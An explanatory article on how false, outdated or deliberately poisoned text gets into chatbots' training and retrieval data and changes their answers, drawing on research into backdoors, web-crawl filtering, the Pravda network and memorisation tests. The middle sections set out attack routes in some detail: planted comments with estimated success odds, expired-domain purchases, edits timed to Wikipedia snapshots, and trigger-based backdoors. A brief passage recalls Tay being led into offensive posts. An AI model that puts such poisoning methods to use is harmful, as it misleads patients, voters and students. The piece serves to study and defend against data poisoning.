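# Corrupted training data and harmful chatbot advice in medicine, elections and history

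## How a chatbot gets its facts and what corrupted data means

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors run on large language models, which compute how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. The model produces an answer by picking one token after another. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer tuned by running the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The model has no list of checked facts. If the text it was trained on was wrong, its answer can be wrong too, and will read as fluently as a correct one.

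Corrupted data means training or retrieved text that is false, altered or outdated, whether or not anyone intended it. Data poisoning is the deliberate kind, in which someone adds or alters data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes bad training data from deliberately poisoned data.

Three invented cases illustrate the harm. A parent asks how much of a liquid painkiller a toddler can have, and the chatbot gives the adult dose. A voter asks when a postal ballot has to arrive, and the chatbot gives a date three days after the real deadline, so the vote does not count. A pupil asks about a massacre that courts and historians have documented in detail, and the chatbot says it probably never happened. The wording of these answers would not warn the person asking that they are wrong.

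### The routes a fact can take

Pretraining, the first stage of training, supplies most of what a model can reproduce without looking anything up. The developer collects text, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trains the model to predict it token by token. If the collection continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" thousands of times, the model learns that "Paris" is the likely continuation. Training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true, so enough pages naming Berlin would push the model towards "Berlin". The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. That is too much to check by hand, so a developer who gathers it from across the web also gathers what attackers and careless authors have put there and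 what remains on abandoned websites.

Pretraining text stops at some date, so a developer may update a finished model by resuming training on newer text, a step called continued pretraining. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, found that continued pretraining on plausible misinformation can replace specific correct facts with false ones without degrading the model's overall performance. A developer who checks only general test scores could therefore miss the errors.

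Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller set of examples, and it shapes how the model answers. People write good replies for the model to imitate, or compare several replies and mark the best, and the developer trains the model to give replies like the ones they preferred. A developer can check these examples more easily than a web-sized corpus, but NIST notes that they may come from many people, which gives an attacker another way to corrupt the data.

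Fine-tuning on clean data does not fully remove earlier corruption. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in the pretraining data of small research models. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that contained none of the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one roughly eleven times its size kept under 15%.

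Unlike training, retrieval happens when the user asks a question. The system searches for documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt (the text that the model receives), and the model writes its answer from them. A false page can therefore do damage without any training run if the search returns it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes an early case: in November 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers from misleading online sources. A retrieved page can also contain hidden commands, since the model receives documents and instructions in one stream. NIST classifies this as a separate attack, called indirect prompt injection, but a false page can do damage without such commands.

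The last route is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. Most of it concerns behaviour, but some of it states facts. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) describes it as a way to give the company's chatbot, Claude, up-to-date information such as the current date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a safety-related correction: the model should send people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the NEDA helpline, which older web pages may well still recommend, has been permanently disconnected. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a similar passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5. It reports that Anthropic suspended and then restored access to two models in the summer of 2026, after the training text had ended, and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from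 this notice".

An error in such a text would reach every user at once, though the developer could correct it by editing a line. However, Anthropic notes that updates to its system prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude, so those companies have to supply current facts themselves.

### Why a blocked page can live on in the weights

Suppose the toddler's dose came from a single bad web page. If the system retrieved that page, the operator can exclude the site so that the next answer doesn't use it. This repair is quick, but it removes only one source at a time. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case where it fell short. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing one group of Russian propaganda sites but still repeated the same stories, citing other unreliable sites instead. McKenzie Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, a company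 that tracks misinformation and sells AI developers a product for filtering it.

If the model learned the dose in training, the operator has no page to exclude. Training on the document slightly adjusted a great many weights that are also used for other facts. Deleting the original from the web does not change a model that already exists. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the same difficulty with personal data, which a model may keep reproducing after the person has removed it from the web.

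NIST distinguishes two ways to remove the influence of particular records from a model. A developer can retrain the model without them, from scratch or from a saved intermediate version, or adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining. Retraining is exact but takes far more computing. Graf and colleagues warn that corrupted pretraining data may require full retraining.

A chatbot that has learned something false in training can still answer correctly if it searches and finds a good document. When it answers from its weights alone, the user has no source to look up and judge, a problem Sadeddine and colleagues call the "source barrier". Links help, but Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) remark in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers.

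### Four causes of the same wrong answer

The chatbot could give the voter the wrong deadline for several reasons, and its answer would read the same in each case. Someone may have planted the wrong date. An election office may have left the page from the previous election online. The town may be so small that a single mistaken forum post is the only text about its deadline. Or the date may not appear in any document, and the model produced it because a date was likely to come next.

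Poisoning, unlike the other causes, is deliberate, and it predates today's chatbots. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. However, it is hard to tell from a document whether a falsehood was planted, because a sincere mistake can have the same wording, and training treats both alike.

Honest error includes popular misconceptions, which a model can learn from text by the many people who share them. It also includes statements that were true when written but are now outdated. In Willison's example of the outdated kind, the system prompt of Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current US president. Without that line, the model's answers would deny this, because its training text ended too early and contained Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for version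 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

A data void is a subject on which little reliable text exists, so a few false pages can dominate. The idea comes from research on search engines. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, applies it to chatbots, defining data voids as searches that return few results from legitimate sources. Sadeghi gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media circulated a story that a Danish pilot and instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military command denied that any such instructor existed. Before the story, the name had led to little beyond an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, and several chatbots repeated the pilot's death as fact. By contrast, news organisations had covered the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha heavily in many languages, and when NewsGuard asked about it, every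 chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

The remaining cause is hallucination, in which a model makes up content. These false statements don't come from false documents, so cleaning the data would not remove them. Sadeddine and colleagues note that models can also invent sources, which makes a fabricated answer look researched. Developers try to reduce hallucination in other ways. For example, Anthropic instructs Claude Fable 5.1 to admit ignorance when it has no real basis for a name or a figure.

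Outsiders struggle to tell these causes apart, as a dispute over Russian propaganda shows. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard attributed this to a deliberate effort to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for relying on obscure ones. In April 2025 they ran their own test, repeatedly asking four chatbots 13 questions in two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (about 5%) supported the false claim and 34 referred to the network's sites, mostly without endorsing them. Those 34 answers all came from narrow questions, which were either taken from NewsGuard's list or closely matched stories that only the network carried. They argue that if the manipulation had worked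 broadly, the sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, and that a data void is therefore the better explanation.

Their result suggests that an ordinary user would seldom see this material, at least in English and with the products available that spring. It is weaker evidence about intent, because someone who invents stories on subjects that nobody else covers would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. One answer can involve both a data void and poisoning, since the first term describes the state of the available text and the second describes what somebody did to it.

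### Backdoors and trigger-free misinformation

Much of the research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The French-English language model in *Gaperon* (2025) contains a harmless one that its developers added for other researchers to study. A sequence of three Latin words in an English text is meant to make the model continue in French, and another sequence is meant to make it switch to German. Without the trigger, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a model with a backdoor behaves normally, so testers can easily overlook the backdoor. Planting one may not take much text. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough.

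The typical backdoor is unlikely to harm a patient or a voter, though, because it responds only to a trigger phrase, such as three words of Latin, that people don't use when they ask about a painkiller. An attacker can use a backdoor by writing the prompt himself or getting the phrase into a document that the model will process, but neither happens in most requests for advice.

Trigger-free misinformation is false content learned in training that affects answers to ordinary questions, without a special phrase to trigger it. Tian and Rizoiu tested it with real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained one set of models on the posts and another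 on neutral text, then asked both for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were stated as fact in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 from the others. Of those 15 answers, 13 were responses to requests that didn't mention arson. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a share that a single story would be unlikely to reach in a web-sized corpus, so the rate can't be applied to commercial products. But the false claim appeared in response to ordinary requests, like those people make when they ask a chatbot for advice.

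The two are harder to tell apart when the trigger is an everyday word. NIST's category of poisoning attacks includes those that spoil the answer to any query containing a chosen word. If that word were the name of a common medicine, patients would set off the attack without knowing it.

### Three grades of evidence

The bushfire study is a controlled experiment. Researchers train the models themselves, change only the documents in question and compare the results, so they can attribute any difference to the false text. However, they use research models under conditions they choose. Tian and Rizoiu say they are not suggesting that any deployed model was trained on those posts.

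Researchers can study a chatbot that the public uses by asking it questions and counting the answers, as NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues did. The counts show what people could have read. But researchers can't see the training data, and often can't see the details of the search, so they have to infer the cause of a wrong answer. The counts also depend heavily on which questions they ask, and become outdated as companies replace their models.

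A constructed scenario is an invented case, like the toddler's dose or the late ballot. It can combine findings from separate experiments into one sequence of events and show who would be harmed and how badly. It is not evidence that the events have happened or a measure of how likely they are.

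## How false text gets into a training set

Before a false web page can get into a model, a crawler, a program that copies web pages, has to fetch it. The developer then extracts the text from the copy, filters out pages that look like junk and removes duplicates. The page can drop out at any of these steps. An outdated election notice goes through the same steps as a planted lie.

### From web page to corpus

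Most large language models are trained partly on Common Crawl, a web archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Common Crawl's crawler does not log in to websites, so it misses much of social media.

Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but those of the major AI companies generally respect it. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the files of reputable news sites with those of sites that a rating organisation had classed as unreliable. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40 and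 50% of reputable sites turn away Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

These website counts don't show how much text a corpus gains or loses. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured that for state media in FineWeb, a public training corpus filtered from Common Crawl. Among the English pages from state-owned or state-funded outlets, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, after mid-2024, probably came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, since their pages fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed far less. The 93% figure uses outlet ratings from 2025, and using ratings from 2022 lowers it to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The share is much larger in languages with little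 text on the web, at 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, so a single government can supply a good part of the training text in those languages.

A crawled page is stored as HTML, the code behind a web page, which mixes the text with menus, buttons and scripts. An extraction program is meant to keep the main text and discard the rest. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and does not run its scripts, so the archive lacks any text that a script would load.

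Next, the developer filters the pages. Simple rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or from blocked addresses. Another program keeps only pages in the languages the developer wants. A quality classifier then scores each page, typically by how much it resembles text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles or teaching material. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, so a well-written article with the wrong ballot deadline could pass, while the correct notice might fail if it were just a table of dates. Some developers do exclude text because of its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their data, partly because Russian law suppresses competing views on some subjects.

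Removing duplicates should limit the advantage of publishing the same text many times, but the effect depends on where the developer looks for copies. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that the crawler fetches month after month can appear in the training set many times. Li and colleagues count 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and say that 58 million would remain after removing duplicates across all crawls.

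### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a text gets through all these steps when an outsider plants it on somebody else's website. They studied comment sections, because a commenter can add text to a page without owning it. In the invented case of the toddler, the wrong dose might stand in a comment under an article on a parenting site. Their formula multiplies three probabilities:

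P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page from the crawl. P(captured) is the chance that the added text is still there after crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. Each probability after the first covers only pages that got through the previous step, so the product is the chance that a page picked at random from the crawl could carry an outsider's text into the training set.

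For P(injectable), they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the next step they worked on saved copies of such pages. They replaced the real comments with short passages, about 37 words long on average, and ran the extraction program that the developers of Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, had used. The passages remained in 71.9% of cases. They then applied Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language check 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference, presumably because the same comment under two different articles still leaves two different pages. The result is:

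0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

About one attempt in 740 would succeed. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 divided by 0.0013).

At the 3.4% rate at which the researchers detected comments, about 6,400 of those 190,000 random pages would have them, and an attacker could skip the rest. However, only about 23% of the pages with comments in the researchers' breakdown by platform accept posts from people without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to go through more than 800,000 random pages to find enough. Graf and colleagues consider anything between 100,000 and a million pages feasible with automated posting. The target of 250 is less certain than the rest of the calculation because it comes from work on backdoors.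 Unlike a backdoor's nonsense trigger phrase, a false dose would have to compete with all the pages that give the right one.

They also point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But the comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl. The 190,000 attempts would yield 250 documents, a tiny fraction of either amount.

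The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from genuine ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the researchers found that replacing those comments had no significant effect. This makes sense because the filters score whole pages. A few dozen words at the bottom of a long article change the score very little, so whether a comment gets in depends mostly on the article above it.

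Anyone can pay an advertising network to show a text on thousands of sites, but Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, which a script fills when a person opens the page. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually inside a separate frame whose content the browser keeps apart from the page. The little text that appeared on the page itself came from the advertising networks' own software, not from advertisers.

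Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether this removes planted text, the researchers had a model paraphrase documents that had already passed the filters. Rewriting would disable many backdoors, since strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents and the trigger phrase of one type of backdoor in 6.7%. But claims in ordinary language survived in 65.3%. The claims tested said that one company's products were better than a competitor's, and harmful advice on a medicine or a ballot would also take the form of a plain assertion.

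The 0.13% estimate applies only to the pipeline that the makers of Dolma 3 published. The large AI companies don't disclose their pipelines, which may crawl different pages and have stricter or looser filters. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They inserted the text into saved pages and tested posting on copies of common website software on their own machines. Real sites may have protections against automated comments that don't show in a saved page, in which case 3.4% is too high. Moderators may also delete a comment before the crawler arrives, which the formula doesn't account for.

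### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Before anyone had followed planted text through the filters, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an attacker could place data in a known training set (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023). They found two ways to do it, both of which exploit the gap between when somebody checks a page and when somebody copies it.

One method targets collections of images with captions. Many of these collections store web addresses instead of the images themselves, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain's registration lapses, whoever buys it can put a different image at the old address. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads in six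 months that they could have corrupted, but they returned only error messages. The method works less well on text from Common Crawl, because the archive keeps its own copies. The new owner of a lapsed clinic website could not alter the archived pages and would have to wait for the crawler to come back.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before a copy is made. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot made during those minutes keeps the bad version permanently. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have used it to get malicious edits into the saved versions of 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They calculated this from past edits and changed no articles. They expect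 the real numbers to be lower because Wikipedia would block accounts that made so many bad edits.

They also searched two image collections for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six affected collections published digital fingerprints of their images, so that users can discard any that have changed. This check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Most of the others had changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying the snapshot by a day to give editors time to catch malicious edits. Of the malicious edits that editors eventually revert, they catch about half within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Neither remedy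 works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and whose legitimate pages change all the time.

### The Pravda network

These studies estimate what an attacker could do. The Pravda network already publishes propaganda on a scale that would suit an attacker, whether or not its operators intend to corrupt training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes hundreds of websites that have presented themselves as news services and spread pro-Kremlin material since 2014. DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The sites address more than eighty countries and regions, largely through machine translation. heise online's *Poisoning training data* dates the network's misinformation only to 2022. The dates may differ because DFRLab counts an older site about Crimea as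 the network's first version.

The network publishes little original writing. About 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, copied from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials, according to NewsGuard figures cited in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the main purpose was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The project called this "LLM grooming". It inferred this motive. The sites do offer crawlers a full directory of their pages, but such directories also help ordinary search engines.

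Some of the material spreads through Wikipedia. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, with nearly half of the links in the Russian edition and 133 in the English one. A sentence that cites a linked article may repeat its claim on Wikipedia, which quality classifiers tend to favour, so the claim can enter a training set even though the link does not bring in the article itself.

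DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reported that Common Crawl had archived 37 articles from the network's main English-language site by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site had published far more than that, and its total was growing faster than the number archived.

Such counts depend on identifying the domains correctly. *The Digital Poisoners*, a self-published analysis by Brandizzi, reports nearly two million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, but this figure probably includes long-established newspapers from Slovakia and Ukraine. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and appears in those newspapers' names, and Slovak and Ukrainian make up two-thirds of the documents. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. He also found these domains more often in the high-quality part of a filtered corpus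 than in the low-quality part. He took this as a failure of the filter, but it would be expected if many of the pages were ordinary journalism.

### From an archived page to a changed answer

DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had entered a model's training data. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released for anyone to download. A base model has not yet been fine-tuned into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. If the continuation matches a long passage word for word, the model almost certainly trained on a copy, because it is unlikely to produce the same words by chance.

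One article passed this test, a January 2023 piece by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

DFRLab found no such trace of the Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's sites, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Results were mixed for Glassbridge, a group of firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Many of its websites load their articles with a script, so the copies in Common Crawl that DFRLab checked were empty, as the advertisements were. But the sites also carry paid press releases, which load without a script. Llama reproduced one of these, a Chinese state broadcaster's announcement of a documentary, almost verbatim.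 It also reproduced phone numbers from announcements by public relations firms linked to Glassbridge.

DFRLab concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and that the 40,000 Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. The evidence for the Pravda articles is much thinner than for the RT piece. Llama's training text ended in December 2023, before Common Crawl had archived more than a handful of them, so the completion test could not show whether any model had trained on them. DFRLab acknowledges this, and also that Meta filters its data before training. The 40,000 is therefore the number of articles in Common Crawl's archive, not the number used in training. Some developers who use the archive will remove the network's sites, as the developers of *TildeOpen LLM* do with Russian propaganda, but others may not.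 Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb after filtering, which gives some reason to worry about these other developers.

The RT result shows that at least one piece of propaganda got into a widely used model, but not how it got there. Other sites may have copied the article, and the model could have learned it from them. DFRLab's explanation, that the model memorised the article because there were many archived copies, is plausible but rests on a single article. The model's failure to recite the Doppelgänger pages is weak evidence that they were absent from its training data. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on each page once or twice and picked up its claims without being able to recite it.

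The model's ability to recite RT's text also doesn't show that it would repeat the story when answering a question. The test prompted the model with RT's own words, which a person asking a chatbot about the laboratories would seldom use. The model may also have trained on articles that refute the story, and fine-tuning changes how it responds. DFRLab argues that few outlets outside Russia covered the subject, which would make it a data void, but it doesn't report asking a chatbot about the laboratories directly.

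A single release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so the 40,000 articles would make up 0.002% of it even if it contained them all. Ordinary reporting on the war in Ukraine as a whole would far outnumber them, but they could still dominate a data void, a topic with little other coverage. So the audit supports a narrower forecast than DFRLab's, namely that a developer who doesn't filter out the network risks wrong answers on obscure stories.

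Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave stronger evidence that text from Chinese state media gets into training data. They took articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected and looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked the official sites would miss most of the text, which other websites had copied.

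They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Unlike DFRLab, they ran the same test on common phrases from the Chinese web, and the models completed the state phrases at least as often. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models in 2026 and found much higher rates. The rates for general web text had risen too, so the increase probably owes more to newer models memorizing text better than to more propaganda in their training data.

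Even these results show only that the models had very likely trained on the text. To find out whether that training changed the models' answers, Waight and colleagues had to further train a model with public weights on the government's articles and compare its answers with those of the original.

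## How false documents change what a model says

A false article in the training data changes a model's answer only if it shifts the probabilities of the next tokens enough. The amount of false text needed depends largely on how much true text about the same point is in the training data.

### How repetition shifts the probabilities

If the voter's question about the ballot deadline has only two possible answers, the true date and a false one, the model computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the model processes a training text that contains one of the dates, the training program adjusts the weights to make that date slightly more likely next time. The other date becomes less likely because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

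The adjustment is larger when the text differs more from the model's prediction. If p is the probability of the false date, a text with the false date shifts the scores in its favour by an amount proportional to 1 − p. A text with the true date shifts them back by an amount proportional to p. If a share f of the texts about this deadline have the false date, the average shift is:

f × (1 − p) − (1 − f) × p = f − p

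Training therefore raises p while it is below f and lowers it while it is above f, so p settles near f. If 990 pages give the true date and 10 give the false one, the false date ends up with a probability of about 1%. If only 5 pages gave the true date, the same 10 false pages would raise that probability to about 67%. A chatbot that always picks the most likely answer would give the true date in the first case and the false date in the second.

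The influence of false documents therefore depends on their share of the texts on the same point. Billions of pages about other subjects would not protect this voter, so a few false pages can dominate a data void.

Real models are less tidy than this because training stops before every probability has settled, and because the model does not keep one fact apart from similar ones, so pages about neighbouring towns' deadlines also affect the answer. The answer also depends on the surrounding text. A model can give the false date a high probability in text that reads like a forum rumour and a low one after a neutral question.

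If every text has the false date, f is 1 and the average shift is 1 − p, which is always positive. The false date then becomes more likely with each text, however unlikely it was at first. This can happen in continued pretraining if the new text repeats a false claim and the developer doesn't include older pages with the correct information.

### An update made mostly of false statements

Churina and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They measured a model's preference between a correct and a false answer as a difference of logarithms:

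ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(false answer)

The result is above zero if the correct answer is more likely than the incorrect one. It is about 1.1 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and about −1.1 if the two are swapped. Researchers often call such a preference a "belief", which doesn't necessarily mean that the model has convictions.

The study paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false answer, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. The researchers stated the true and false versions in many styles, from news reports to forum posts, and continued the pretraining of four openly available models on this material alone. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. They gave it 27 to 33% of the time when half the statements were false, and more than 55% of the time when 90 or 100% were, with a peak of about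 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives more than 55% for the whole range from 50 to 100% false statements, but the detailed results reach that figure only at 90% and above.

Another 25 to 35% of answers typically matched neither option, and this proportion changed little as the share of false documents rose. False answers mostly replaced correct ones, so a developer could not have relied on vaguer answers as a warning.

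Few web pages give gold the wrong atomic number, and a real update would cover a vast range of subjects instead of 52 facts, so the percentages can't predict how a commercial chatbot would behave. The experiment is closer to an update on a narrow new subject about which most of the available text is wrong.

The models often changed suddenly, preferring the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switching within a few checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Churina and colleagues suggest that the false association builds up unnoticed until it passes a threshold. Their counting method may partly explain the suddenness, because it registers a switch when one answer becomes more probable than the other, even if the probabilities change gradually.

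The researchers also looked at where in the model the change took place. A model processes a prompt in successive layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at a particular layer. For the question about the fastest animal, one corrupted model favoured "cheetah" until layer 26 and then switched to "tiger". When the researchers copied the original model's internal state into a late layer of the corrupted one, up to 56.8% of the false preferences switched back to the correct answer. The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the less this helped.

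When asked to explain their false answers, models at an early stage of corruption gave coherent reasons, for instance that helium has four protons. The false text was in English, but the models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, where they more often gave an unclear answer than the planted one. Overall performance held up only in part. Scores on tests of truthfulness and harmlessness were mostly stable, but scores on a test of everyday common sense fell sharply, much more than after the same training without false statements.

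### Count or share

The best-known result on data poisoning seems to contradict the idea that the share of poisoned documents in the training data matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document combined ordinary text with a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens.

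With 250 documents or more, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Yet 250 documents worked about equally well in a model with 600 million weights, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and in one with 13 billion, where they made up 0.00016%. Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 from these results to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try.

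The number can't be applied to false advice. The trigger did not occur in the clean text, so every text that contained it continued with gibberish. In the formula, f was 100% for that phrase in every model, whatever the size of the corpus. The model only had to see enough examples to learn the pattern, and somewhere between 100 and 250 were enough. A false dose of a common painkiller, by contrast, would have to compete with the many pages that give the right one.

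Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of planted examples determined whether this worked, even when the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They leave open whether other behaviours, particularly more complex ones, would need more than 250 documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a commercial chatbot.

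Training on clean text can weaken even a backdoor. In another of their experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. Training on any text changes weights that the backdoor depends on, so the clean text could weaken the backdoor without contradicting it.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuning attack in which the share of planted examples in the training data mattered more than their number. They instructed a model to write short answers with a positive attitude to a target, such as Catholicism, and removed the answers that referred to it. They then fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name a favourite, these models often named the target. In one comparison of two mixtures that were both 40% planted, 2,000 planted examples with 3,000 clean ones had the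 same effect as 4,000 with 6,000.

The two 40% mixtures may have matched because neither had much effect, so that comparison is less decisive than it looks. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post about the work, reports that planted answers to open-ended questions had no effect when mixed half and half with clean examples. The stronger evidence is that 5,000 planted answers of this kind, only slightly more than the 4,000 in the larger mixture, made the model name Catholicism more than half the time when no clean examples were added.

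A reader commenting under *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggests why it conflicts with Souly and colleagues. Every clean example works against an attack meant to change a model's behaviour in general, but clean examples without the trigger do nothing to counter what a model does when the trigger appears. This fits the formula and also explains why both groups could get their results in fine-tuning.

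False advice resembles the second kind of attack because it has no trigger. The parallel is loose, since a favourable attitude to a religion is not a factual claim, and clean text about doses should counter a false dose more than clean text in general does. Draganov and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet predict how little planted text is enough to cause a particular change.

### What remains after fine-tuning

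False text may change a model in pretraining, but users normally meet the model only after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted texts favouring one company over a rival in training data and measured the effect before and after fine-tuning. They compared the probabilities of two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. Before fine-tuning, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained without the planted texts preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of cases. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, this rose to 71.5%, a shift of 19.0 percentage points. After fine-tuning, a shift of 2.6 points remained.

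| Planted share of training tokens | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

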